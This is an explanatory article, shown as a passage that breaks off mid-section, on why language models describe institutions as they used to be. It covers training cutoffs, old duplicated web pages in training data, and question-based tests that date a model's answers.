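# Why language models describe institutions as they used to be

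## How a language model can hold an outdated picture of an institution

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on such models, and people ask them about companies, governments, universities and public figures. Some of the answers are out of date. A chatbot may name a chief executive who has since left, or describe a firm as thriving when it has been in trouble for two years. The usual explanation, that the model's training text ended before the news arrived, is right in many cases. But models also give outdated answers about changes that their training text did cover, and those answers must have a different cause.

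### Training, cutoffs and retrieval

The first and largest stage of building a language model is pretraining, in which the model predicts the next piece of text across a huge collection of web pages, books and other writing. As it does so, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In post-training, developers train the pretrained model on instructions, sample answers and graded attempts until it behaves as an assistant. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, describes its current models in these terms and adds that it filters the text and removes duplicates. Training on a thousand articles about an institution leaves the model with tendencies to continue sentences about it in some ways and not in others, rather than with a dated file on it.

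The knowledge cutoff is the latest date that a developer says the training text covers. Anthropic lists June 2026 for its four newest models. But coverage can be uneven before that date. For Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the data, while its *Claude Fable 5.1*, a documentation page that compares several models, gives February 2025 as the "reliable" cutoff. The last months before a cutoff are probably thinly covered, because people keep writing about any given month for years afterwards. The effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that best matches the model's knowledge, can be years earlier still.

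After training, a model's weights do not change until developers train it again. Newer information can still reach the model through its input, the text it processes along with the question. In retrieval, software finds documents when the question is asked, often by web search, and adds them to the input. Developers also write notices into it by hand. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a set of standing instructions for a model with a May 2026 cutoff, includes a short account of how US export controls led the company to suspend two other models that June. The notice is the model's only source for the episode. Under the same instructions, the model should warn users that its information about current office-holders may be outdated and suggest a search.

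### What "belief" means for a model

Philosophers disagree about whether language models can have beliefs, but a modest sense of the word is enough for discussing outdated answers, such as when a model names a former chief executive as the current one. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) borrowed such a sense from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who treats a belief as an informational state, separate from any desire. They preferred "belief" to "knowledge" partly because philosophers traditionally require knowledge to be true. One of their tests measured whether a model gave the same answer when a question was reworded. The small models of the time scored under 70%, and Hase and colleagues concluded that these models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent.

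Recent models do better on a more demanding test. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave each model 16 different requests about each of several hundred uncertain cases, such as whether a patient had kidney disease. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They inferred one number per case, a degree of belief, from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. The predictions ranked the remaining responses correctly about 80 to 95% of the time for the most capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones.

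A belief in this limited sense is a tendency to favour one answer even when the question is reworded. It comes in degrees, like a probability, and doesn't imply awareness or conviction. It may also be specific to a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder found that the inferred beliefs changed while a model reasoned step by step. Similarly, a retrieved article can change a chatbot's answer without changing its weights.

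### Changes after the cutoff and changes before it

A post-cutoff change is a change in the world that happened after a model's training text ended. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a case where the correct answer at the model's cutoff differs from the correct answer now. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 2, which has a cutoff of September 2022, was asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024 and answered Tom Wolf. Josh Shapiro had taken office in January 2023, so the model could have named him only by a lucky guess. The paper distinguishes outdated answers like this one from invented ones. When asked who coaches the Croatian football club NK Lokomotiva in 2026, the same model answered Bilić, a name that appears nowhere in the paper's record of the club's coaches.

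A within-cutoff lag is an outdated answer about a change that the training text covered. Another of their examples happens to show one. Asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel. The correct answer is Luis Enrique, who became coach after the cutoff. But the club had dismissed Tuchel in December 2020, so the model's answer had been out of date for almost two years when the training text ended.

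*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models favour an outdated answer. It tested four small, openly available pretrained models on 8,746 handovers of posts between 2010 and 2024, including those of heads of government, chief executives and football coaches. On a plain question, the models rated the former holder above the successor in 53 to 54% of cases. In many cases, though, a model could not readily produce the successor's name, giving it a very low probability even when the question included the right date. The study set those cases aside. Among the handovers for which a model could demonstrably produce the newer name, 4 to 10% showed a true conflict, meaning that the model still favoured the old one. Putting a date in front of the question brought out the newer name in 61 to 81% of these conflicts. The fault is therefore real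 but much rarer than a raw count of old answers suggests. The models had at most eight billion weights and no post-training, so the rates are a poor guide to current chatbots.

Commercial models have shown a similar problem. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, reports that Anthropic's system prompt for Opus 4.6 included a statement that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on January 20, 2025. Willison explains that the model would otherwise deny this, because of its training cutoff and what it had learned about Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. Yet Anthropic dates the end of that model's training data to August 2025, seven months after the inauguration. Anthropic removed the statement for Opus 4.7, whose training data run to January 2026.

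Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, trained one model on text up to September 2017 and another on the same amount of text, some of it from 2018 and 2019. They tested both on articles from those two years. Perplexity, a measure of how unfamiliar a text is to a model, was 6 to 16% higher for the model with the older text, and the gap was wider for later articles. Predictions of names and numbers deteriorated fastest, and using a larger model did not solve the problem. The models could handle a new word once it had appeared earlier in the same input, because they could copy it. This helps explain why retrieval works.

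Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, studied conflicting statements within the training period. A model trained on both "LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers" and "LeBron James plays for the Lakers", without dates, may end up with low confidence in either, an effect they called averaging. Their model trained on undated news from 2010 to 2018 did worse than single-year models on facts that held for less than five years, and it often answered with the name that was more prominent over the whole period. Adding the year to each training example helped somewhat.

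### Facts and reputations

A time-sensitive fact, such as who leads a company, has one correct answer at any moment and changes on a specific day. Researchers can check it against a record, and both Elbadry and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues took their timelines from Wikidata, a public database. An institution's reputation for being well run, safe, declining or trustworthy shifts over months, and no database records the day it changed. Writers disagree about it in the same week, and an article that praised a company's management in 2016 may have been right at the time.

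An outdated reputation is harder to demonstrate than an outdated fact. One reliable report of an appointment establishes who the chief executive is, however many older pages name someone else. With a reputation, the number of people who hold a view is part of the evidence, and a favourable answer may be outdated or may be a defensible minority opinion. The early literature touched on the problem but did not measure it for institutions. Lazaridou and colleagues noticed that their older model struggled with terms such as "MeToo" and "BlackLivesMatter", whose public discussion had changed. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) warned of "value lock-in", in which a model trained on the text of one period can preserve that period's norms after society's norms have changed. They were forecasting a risk, and it concerned social norms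 more than companies, but the mechanism would be the same.

### A weighted average over periods

A short formula makes the averaging problem precise:

P(answer | question) = Σₜ P(t | question) × P(answer | question, t)

The left side is the probability that a model gives a certain answer to a question. The letter t stands for a period, say 2015 to 2022, and Σ means summing over all periods. P(t | question) is the weight of period t in the model's answer, given the wording of the question, and the weights sum to 1. P(answer | question, t) is the probability of the answer if it depended only on text from period t.

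The formula is a standard identity in probability theory, but it simplifies how a language model works, because an ordinary model has no separate compartment for each period. In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) built a model that does. They trained six small models on two-year slices of web text from 2013 to 2024 and combined their predictions in a weighted sum, leaving out any model whose slice was later than the date of the question. In an ordinary model, the weights on each period are implicit and can't be read off directly. The date effect that Hossain and colleagues found is still consistent with the formula, since a phrase such as "as of 2024" would move weight towards recent text.

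Take an invented company. The training text contains 900 pages about it from 2015 to 2022, and every one calls it well run. Another 100 pages date from 2023 to 2025, after a run of scandals, and 80 of these call it badly run while 20 still call it well run. Suppose first that the model has no sense of date, so that each page counts the same. The early period then gets a weight of 0.9 and the recent one 0.1, and the probability of "badly run" is

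0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, or 8%.

If only the recent pages counted, the probability of "badly run" would be 80%. If the recent pages carry a share w of the total weight, the probability is 0.8 × w, which passes one half only when w exceeds 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. Since the recent pages make up a tenth of the total, each would have to count more than 15 times as much as an older page for "badly run" to become the majority answer.

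A model that always gives its most probable answer would call the company well run every time and never express the minority view, whether that view stood at 8% or 49%. Weidinger and colleagues raised a related worry that systems that always choose the most probable next word can entrench the most common view.

The two kinds of lag affect this sum differently. If the training text had ended in December 2022, the sum would include no recent period. "Badly run" would get 0%, and no change in the weights could raise it; someone would have to supply newer documents. With a cutoff at the end of 2025, the recent evidence is included, and the problem is how much weight it gets. Facts also behave differently from reputations. Suppose the 900 old pages named one chief executive and the 100 new pages all named a successor. A model without a sense of date would name the successor 10% of the time, although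 the pages do not conflict once a reader knows when each was written.

The example is simplified because it sorts pages by year and ignores the dates mentioned in them. A 2024 article may be mostly about the company's good years, and a sentence such as "until 2022 the firm had an excellent reputation" is evidence about the firm both before and after 2022. The date of a page is also often uncertain. Faro and colleagues sorted text by the date a program copied it from the web, and they warn that many of the pages were older.

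The 900-to-100 split is also invented, and for a real company it could be reversed. Dhingra and colleagues point out that web collections tend to hold more new documents than old ones, which would favour the newer picture. But in the sample that Faro and colleagues used, only about a tenth of the text came from 2023 and 2024.

Some pages also influence a model more than others. One press report may appear hundreds of times unless developers remove the copies, and developers give extra training on sources they favour. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, describes a stage after the main pretraining run that uses 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of selected high-quality text. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the equivalent stage for the earlier OLMo 2 reused Wikipedia and a collection of academic papers from pretraining. A Wikipedia article about the invented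 company would therefore have more influence than a typical single page, and whether that helped would depend on how current the article was. Later stages can also shift the year that a model implicitly treats as the present. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimated that year from a model's use of verb tenses. On average, the estimate fell within a year of the end of the training data, and in the OLMo 2 models it moved between training stages as the data changed.

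Post-training and standing instructions can again change how much weight the model gives each period, or change how it expresses that weighting. Anthropic instructs Claude Opus 5 to answer as a well-informed person in May 2026 would, in effect asking it to favour the latest period in its training text. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's apps also supply the current date at the start of every conversation. Software that uses the model through the programming interface does not get those instructions, so the same model could lean towards a different year depending on how a question arrives.

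## How much old text the training data contains

The invented company had 900 old pages and 100 new ones. Whether real institutions have a similar split depends on the training text. A few research groups publish theirs in full, and most of that text comes from Common Crawl, an archive that began copying the web in 2007 and releases a new snapshot, or crawl, about once a month.

These pages are hard to sort by age. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) lists the information that accompanies the text in ten large collections. Some include the date on which a program copied the page, but none has a field for the date of writing. The text itself seldom indicates when it was written. In the Wikipedia copies used in *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026), over 97% of the articles did not mention the year of the copy.

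### Dating a model by its Wikipedia

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) dealt with the missing dates by using Wikipedia, which records the date of every edit. They took 5,000 of its most heavily edited articles and downloaded each one as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023. Then they measured several models' perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on the first 512 tokens of each version. If a model was trained on many copies of an article's 2019 version, it should predict that version slightly better than the 2017 or 2022 version.

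For each month, Cheng and colleagues discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the scores and averaged the rest. They rescaled the averages so that each model's best month scored 0 and its worst scored 1. The month with the lowest score is the effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The dip around that month is often broad, and they advise reading it as a spread of dates. The rescaling also hides the dip's original depth, so the method shows which period a model fits best but not by how much.

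In the second half of the work, they checked the training data. They built a search index over nearly 4 trillion tokens of text from several open collections, searched it for the opening of each article and kept the ten best matches. They counted a match as a copy of the article if it differed from one of the monthly versions by less than about 20% of its characters, and assigned each copy to the month whose version it resembled most. Because the search stopped at ten matches per article, the result is only a sample of the copies.

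The Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J model families were trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte open collection of text. Their perplexity dropped noticeably at March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the Pile, so their stated and effective dates agreed.

RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's LLaMA models, gave a different result. It includes a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model trained on it best fitted versions from around mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia copies in the training data matched versions from before 2023. That percentage shows little by itself, because the test covered 81 months before 2023 and only four months of 2023, so copies spread evenly over the whole period would have been 95% from before 2023. The better evidence is that the copies were most numerous around 2019, the same period that the model fitted best.

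The developers of Falcon, another open model, excluded Wikipedia's own site from their web data. A version of Falcon trained only on that data still had an effective cutoff of about January 2020, because other websites republish Wikipedia articles. Model size made little difference, as Pythia models with 460 million to 12 billion weights all had their lowest point at the same date.

One test went against the idea that older text dominates. Cheng and colleagues also collected 500 *New York Times* articles for each month from January 2016 to July 2020. The models' perplexity on these articles started to rise in early 2020, when the models' web data ended, so the effective cutoff for news matched the stated one. Newspapers mostly leave old articles alone, while Wikipedia editors keep rewriting the same pages. The lag appeared in text that exists in many versions. Text about an institution includes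 both revised pages, such as its encyclopedia entry or "about us" page, and news articles that stay mostly unchanged.

### Why old versions pile up

Cheng and colleagues give two causes. The first is that a new crawl contains many old pages. Crawling software saves whatever is online at the time, including pages that haven't been updated in years and outdated copies of Wikipedia on other sites. A crawl from 2023 contained versions of articles going back to 2016. The second cause is that RedPajama's developers included several older crawls, one of them from April 2019, so some of its old copies were up to date when the crawler saved them.

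*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) measured the age of crawled pages more directly, using C4, a cleaned version of that April 2019 crawl. It checked when the Internet Archive, a separate web library, had first recorded each of a million random addresses from C4. By this estimate, 92% of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019, and some of the rest were 10 to 20 years old at the time of the crawl. The estimate is rough because the Archive had recorded only about 65% of the addresses, it sometimes reaches a page months late, and an old address can hold new text.

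Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026), in *RefinedGAW*, followed the websites of German academic institutions through 26 crawls between 2012 and 2025. Of the 111 million distinct texts they extracted from web pages, 32% appeared in at least two crawls, compared with 58% for PDF files. These figures probably understate how much text stays online, since each crawl reaches only about half of the pages it could and so may miss pages that still exist. But universities may keep old pages online longer than companies do.

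The second cause is duplicates that the filters miss. Developers remove repeated text because a model gains little from training on it many times, but a filter that looks for identical passages misses copies with trivial changes. In Falcon's data, Cheng and colleagues found two versions of the article on the Qing dynasty that differed only in their footnote numbers. In RedPajama, they found ten identical copies of the article on the actor Adam Sandler, although the developers had already filtered out repeated paragraphs.

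Some developers deliberately keep duplicates. FineWeb, a very large open collection, removes them only within each crawl, so a page that stays online for five years can be included many times. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million articles by state-owned or state-influenced media from FineWeb and its multilingual companion. Removing duplicates across the whole set would have left 58 million. *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) notes that many developers stop the filtering early, and that the remaining near-copies give extra weight to documents common on the web.

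Stricter filters might delete updated pages. For this reason, *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025), which assembled 114 monthly crawls, did not compare new months against old ones. The pages at risk are those in which "a few key facts have changed but most text remains the same", such as a company's leadership page with one new name. A filter will treat the old and new versions as duplicates, and the model is then trained on whichever one the filter keeps.

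*Git History Is a Pangenome* (2026) applied a standard filter to every past version of the files in a set of software projects. The filter kept whichever version came first in an arbitrary order, so it kept the current version of only 40% of the files in mature projects and 52% in a random selection. The percentages may be quite different for web pages, but a filter that ignores dates will also keep some old versions in place of current ones.

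Removing duplicates can even make a model's information older. The Pile's developers deliberately included their March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. A second version of Pythia was trained on the Pile after a filter had removed duplicates, including those extra copies of Wikipedia. In this version, the sharp dip at March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier, towards the scattered old copies from Common Crawl. This comparison is the closest thing to an experiment in *Dated Data*, since the two sets of models differ mainly in how often they were trained on the same text. The filter removed other duplicates too, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean, but it is fairly direct evidence that the number of copies affects which period a model fits.

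### Plenty of new text, but not about the change

Dhingra and colleagues said nearly the opposite, that the web has more new documents than old ones because people update old pages and publish more every year. They offered this as background and did not count documents, but the dates from C4 broadly agree with them. They worried that models would fail to learn facts from the distant past, when there was less text.

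Both descriptions can be correct, because the total amount of text and the amount about one institution since it changed are different quantities. Suppose people have written about an institution for n years, and each year's output is g times the previous year's. If the institution changed k years before the cutoff, the share of the text written after the change is

(1 − g⁻ᵏ) / (1 − g⁻ⁿ)

or simply k / n if output doesn't grow. With a ten-year record this gives:

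| Time from change to cutoff | No growth | 20% growth a year | 50% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 20% | 34% |
| 2 years | 20% | 36% | 57% |
| 3 years | 30% | 50% | 72% |
| 5 years | 50% | 71% | 88% |

In the middle column, 71% of all the text comes from the most recent five years, as Dhingra and colleagues would expect. Yet two years after an institution changes, nearly two thirds of the text about it still predates the change. With a very long record, the newer text reaches half of the total once yearly output has doubled, which takes 3.8 years at 20% growth.

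The growth rates are only illustrative, and the sum counts everything written after the change as describing the new state of affairs. In practice, articles about a new chief executive often discuss the old one, and neglected pages get republished unchanged. On the other hand, a scandal can produce more text in a month than an obscure firm attracted in its whole history, so the new description quickly becomes the more common one. The lag should therefore be worst for institutions that change quietly after a long period of attention. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) starts from the similar premise that a president's popularity in the training text can skew which president a model treats as current.

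Training data also contains little text about the last months before the cutoff, which adds to the lag. If a fraud comes to light a month before the cutoff, the data includes the first news reports but not coverage of the trial, the findings of the official inquiry or the revised encyclopedia entry.

Recent crawls may also be missing some of the best reporting. Common Crawl has removed *New York Times* articles from its recent crawls and stopped collecting them, according to Cheng and colleagues. In the English state-media pages that Li, Haider and colleagues studied, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. They attribute the last jump, from late 2024, to publishers blocking crawlers. Pages from independent broadcasters fell several-fold, while pages from controlled outlets changed much less. State media make up well under 1% of the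 pages in that collection. But if commercial newspapers are blocking crawlers at a similar rate, the newest text about an institution will contain less independent criticism and relatively more of what the institution publishes about itself.

### How newer collections treat age

The developers of some newer open models do favour recent text, at least when choosing between duplicates. *Olmo 3* describes web data from 104 crawls ending in December 2024. Removing exact copies cut the pool from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. The developers then grouped near-duplicates and kept the most recently crawled document in each group. This should help with the leadership page, though a crawl date is only the latest date the text could have been written. The method would keep a stale copy crawled from an abandoned site in 2024 over a better version crawled in 2022.

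The rule also applies only to the web pages. Olmo 3's separate copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023, 21 months before the end of its crawls, and its collection of scientific papers from arXiv ends in April 2023. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on another open model, gives a cutoff for nearly every source. The main web data run to July 2024, the US court opinions to early 2024 and Wikipedia to the end of 2023. A set of European Parliament debates stops in 2012 and a set of old books in 1919, so a single knowledge cutoff for such a model would describe only its newest source.

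K2-V2's developers also preferred newer documents within groups of near-duplicates, but they put curated sources ahead of web crawls, so a Wikipedia article from late 2023 would presumably replace a fresher copy that a crawler saved in 2024. They then repeated each document according to how many duplicates it had, on the theory that people copy good text. A page with two to five copies went in three times, and one with more than a thousand went in ten times. Many of the small groups were versions of a single page, such as a staff list, edited gradually over the years. The latest staff list therefore goes in three times, which helps a model name the current director, but a new article about trouble at the same institution goes in only once if nobody has copied it yet.

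*Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) combines 101 crawls from 2013 to 2024. Exact duplicates were removed across all the crawls, which does not remove edited versions of the same page.

In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested how the age of training text affects a model. They split three large web collections by crawl year and trained a separate small model on each year. Models best predicted text from years close to their training year, and their predictions worsened more on newer text than on older text. This fits what Lazaridou and colleagues found earlier, that models do worse on news published after their training data.

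Thomas and colleagues then compared training on all the web text up to a certain date with training on only the last five years of it. The recent text usually gave lower perplexity on the following year's web pages and on PubMed, a database of medical research, but had no clear advantage on arXiv papers. They suggest using text less often as it ages, rather than discarding it. They say developers currently tune their mixtures for subject and quality without directly considering age.

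Their measurements also give reason to doubt that the newest text is up to date. In the two collections that extend past 2022, the estimated share of AI-generated text was flat until the release of ChatGPT and rose sharply afterwards. A chatbot that writes about a company in 2025 may repeat a description it learned from pages of 2020, and that old description will then look recent in a later model's training data. Thomas and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

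### What counts leave open

Counting pages does not measure their influence on a model. The Pythia comparison shows that repetition matters, but it does not show that a thousand casual mentions outweigh one detailed article. Counting is also difficult because, as *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) points out, the same piece of knowledge can appear in many wordings. "The board dismissed her", "her successor took over in May" and "the former chief executive" all describe the same departure, so a search for one phrase will miss the others.

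Perplexity on Wikipedia has a similar limit. Most of an article stays the same from one year to the next, so the test measures how familiar a model is with the wording, not which answer it would give. A model could fit the 2019 version of a company's article best and still name the chief executive appointed in 2022. The 5,000 most edited articles are also about unusually prominent subjects. A regional hospital or a mid-sized manufacturer may have a page that nobody has revised for years, so every copy of it is out of date.

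Leading developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot repeat the full analysis on the models most people use. Cheng and colleagues did run the perplexity half of the test on three models whose weights were public but whose data were not. Mistral and Llama 2 fitted much earlier versions of Wikipedia, while Google's Gemma fitted versions from around 2021. *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), an article by Ai2, the organisation behind the Olmo models, quotes Marone as saying that the team could not verify the findings for closed models as it could for Olmo. All of these models are at least two years old, and developers may have weighted old and new text quite differently in their successors.

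## Question tests that date a model's answers

Unlike perplexity tests, question tests measure a model's answers directly. Researchers choose questions whose correct answers have changed several times, such as who manages a football club, and ask them without mentioning a date. They then compare each answer with the correct one for every year. If a model with a 2022 cutoff names the person who held the job until 2019, its answer is correct for 2019 but not for 2022. One old answer is weak evidence, so researchers use thousands to find the year that the model's answers fit best.

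### Llama 2 and the year 2019

Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, ran this test on models that are now several generations old. They built 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables that include dates and used GPT-4 to word them. Each question had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023, with an average of 15.6. They reserved 9,000 questions for testing and about 10,000 for training, and no Wikipedia page contributed to both sets. They checked 200 questions by hand and found 185 sound.

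They scored each answer by the words it shared with the correct one:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the model's answer + words in the correct answer)

If the correct answer is "Maria Silva" and the model writes only "Silva", F1 is 2 × 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.67, or 67 on a scale of 0 to 100.

Meta's Llama 2 has a cutoff of September 2022, but its answers matched 2019 best. In the perplexity tests, it also matched much earlier versions of Wikipedia. The largest version, with 70 billion weights, scored 17.2 when its answers were graded against those for 2022, and 55.9 when each was graded against whichever year it matched best. Some of that difference is inevitable, because a question with 15 past answers gives the model 15 chances to match one. Still, the model often gave an answer that had once been correct, and gave the latest one much less often.

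A plain yearly score treats an answer that is one year out of date the same as one that was never correct. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a score that cuts the credit by a fifth for each year of distance:

score for year j = maxᵢ (F1ᵢ × 0.8^|i − j|)

Here F1ᵢ measures how well the model's answer matches the correct answer for year i, and "max" selects the year that gives the highest result. Suppose the target year is 2022 and the model names someone who left in 2019. The answer is three years old, so it scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51, about half of full credit. A name that was never correct scores 0.

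Llama 2 scored 34.1 for 2022 on this measure. Dividing that by 55.9 gives 0.61, the discount for an answer about 2.2 years away. So the answers that were right for some year were, on average, at least two years away from 2022.

### Newer answers that the model had already learned

Zhao and colleagues then tried to make the model's answers more current. The simplest method was a prompt that added "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question and put five sample questions with 2022 answers before it. They also tried fine-tuning (brief extra training) on 5,000 questions paired with their 2022 answers, with no mention of a year. To avoid teaching new facts, they first drew ten answers to each question from the model and chose the questions where it came closest to the correct answer. In a variant called adaptive fine-tuning, they taught the model to state the latest year for which it knew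 an answer and then give that answer.

| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | Match with 2022 | Match with 2021 | Match with any year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 17.2 | 19.8 | 55.9 |
| Prompted towards 2022 | 27.4 | 23.9 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned towards 2022 | 27.9 | 23.7 | 55.4 |
| Fine-tuned towards 2021 | 20.8 | 29.2 | 56.7 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 25.7 | 23.5 | 57.9 |

Fine-tuning towards 2022 raised the score for that year by 62%, from 17.2 to 27.9, but hardly changed the score that accepts answers correct for any year. The model mostly replaced older answers with newer ones rather than answering more questions correctly. The prompt worked almost as well without changing any weights, so most of the newer answers must have come from pretraining. At least part of the original error was therefore a within-cutoff lag.

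Learning the expected format probably does not explain why fine-tuning helped, because training on answers in the same format from randomly chosen years did not move the model towards the present. Fine-tuning might instead have supplied facts that were useful in the test. The model's answers improved no more on the test questions that most resembled training questions than on the others, but a fact can help with a question that looks different. For example, learning which club a player joined in 2022 may help with a question about that season's top scorer. The training answers may also have taught the model which people were prominent in 2022. The prompt worked with only five sample answers, which suggests that these effects were small.

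Ordinary post-training did not have the same benefit. Tülu 2, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions, scored 16.2 for 2022, slightly less than the original. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on Natural Questions, a popular question set published in 2019, moved its answers towards 2017. Zhao and colleagues suspect that much of the information in that set dates from around 2017. If so, developers who train a new model on old questions and answers may be teaching it to give outdated answers.

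Llama 2 had probably not learned some of the newer knowledge, or had learned it only weakly. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of the model towards six years. When each copy was tested on its own year, the 2019 copy scored highest, and the 2010 and 2015 copies scored higher than the 2022 and 2023 copies. Training towards 2010 raised the score for that year to 2.8 times its original level. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the pretraining text contained too little about the most recent facts. So Llama 2 seems to have had some newer answers that it did not give by default and to have lacked others, but outsiders cannot measure the proportions because Meta has not published the training text.

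### Famous names and long tenures

A model may give an outdated answer simply because that answer is famous. If a club has had one famous manager and four little-known ones, a model may name the famous one whatever the year. Dhingra and colleagues' model similarly favoured names that were prominent over the whole training period. Zhao and colleagues discarded 90% of the questions whose answers were numbers or very common, so that a model could not score well by repeating them. But they measured the popularity of each Wikipedia page, not of each past answer, and a former office-holder may be much better known than the current one. A cleaner test would compare former and current office-holders who are equally famous.

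Long tenures can also make a model seem to lag. Suppose a university appointed a new president in 2012, 2016 and 2020, and the training text is spread evenly from 2012 to the end of 2021. The president appointed in 2020 accounts for two of the ten years of coverage. A model that named the presidents in proportion to coverage would name that president 20% of the time and each of the others 40%. Its answers would be right twice as often for any year from 2012 to 2019 as for 2020 or 2021, even though the model gave old and new text the same weight.

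This probably explains little of the Llama 2 result. On average, each question covered 21.5 years and had 15.6 answers, so a typical answer lasted about 1.4 years. That could lower the scores for the last year or so but is unlikely to produce a peak three years before the cutoff. The effect should be larger for chief executives and university presidents, who usually stay in their posts longer. Researchers could reduce it by comparing questions whose answers change equally often. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) provides suitable labels for 4,031 questions, including whether the rate of change is constant or depends on circumstances.

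### Correct names with wrong dates

A model can give the right name and still get the dates wrong. In *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated questions from databases that record when each fact began and ended. They asked eight models for the current answer and the dates that supported it. One model correctly named Sweden's monarch but gave the wrong date for the start of the reign.

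On questions drawn from Wikipedia, the models gave the right answer 57% of the time on average, but gave the right answer with the right date only 35% of the time. The drop varied widely between models. Gemma 2, with 27 billion weights, fell from 69% to 33%, while Llama 3.1, with 70 billion, fell only from 65% to 57%. On questions about same-sex marriage laws, the average fell from 84% to 41%.

One possible explanation is that the models often chose a familiar name that happened to be the current one. If so, some of their correct answers were lucky, and choosing the familiar name would produce outdated answers after the next handover. But dates are also harder to remember than names, which may explain part of the gap. The software that checked the dates agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier.

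The wording of a question also affects the result. Kim and colleagues found that models handled simple conditions such as "in 2025" best and struggled when a condition involved both a start and an end date. When asked which US president's term had ended exactly half a year before January 20, 2001, one model answered Bill Clinton, whose term ended on that day. No president fits, and the model had probably matched the date without working out the condition. Likewise, a model given a phrase such as "as of 2022" might produce a newer name by association, without having put the office-holders in order.

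Whether models answer better about older or more recent periods varies between tests. On questions about countries, accuracy rose gradually as the year asked about moved from 1985 to 2010. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found that on French quiz questions, models scored highest on historical and timeless topics and lower on the period since 2000. The drop was smaller in several of the larger models. Many of the recent questions were about news and popular culture, which were among the models' weakest subjects, so recency was not the only reason for the low scores.

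### Outdated answers in the tests themselves

The answer keys of older tests also go out of date. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined five popular sets of factual questions published between 2017 and 2023. They selected the questions whose answers can change, 2 to 20% of each set, and searched the web in July 2025 for the current answers. One set still gave China as the world's most populous country, so a model that correctly answered India would have been marked wrong.

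In four of the sets, 24 to 37% of the stored answers to these questions were out of date. Jiang and colleagues report 64% for the fifth, a set of yes/no questions called BoolQ, but that figure conflicts with their other results. GPT-4o-mini matched the current answer on 78% of the BoolQ questions, including 17% where it did not match the stored answer. It therefore matched both on 61%, so at most 39% of the stored answers can have been out of date. Reviewers judged about 90% of a sample of the web search results to be accurate, so some stored answers were probably counted as out of date by mistake.

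The same tests show that models released at about the same time can differ in how current their answers are. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini matched 37% of the current answers and 24% of the stored ones. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, matched about 23% of each, and on BoolQ it matched 70% of the stored answers and 58% of the current ones. Both models came out in July 2024, and Llama's stated cutoff is two months later than GPT-4o-mini's, so a later cutoff does not guarantee more current answers. Size may account for some of the difference, but OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4o-mini.

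Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of size with four Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights. The larger ones favoured current answers more strongly. From the 7-billion-weight model to the 14-billion-weight one, the match with current answers on Natural Questions rose from 18% to 24%, and the match with stored answers from 15% to 18%. Since both scores rose, the larger model may simply have retained more facts from every period. Old text in the input had a stronger effect than size. When Jiang and colleagues included the background passages that come with BoolQ, the 7-billion-weight model went from favouring current answers by 3 percentage points to favouring stored ones by 12.

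### Models with more than one cutoff

Another kind of test asks about events that happened on known dates. Each question covers a single event, so it tests whether the model learned about that event, not which of several successive answers it prefers. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,713 such questions for *LLMLagBench*, using news reports published between January 2021 and October 2025. They chose facts that nobody could have predicted and scored the answers from 0 to 2 with the help of another model. They then used a statistical method to look for dates after which a model's average score dropped sharply.

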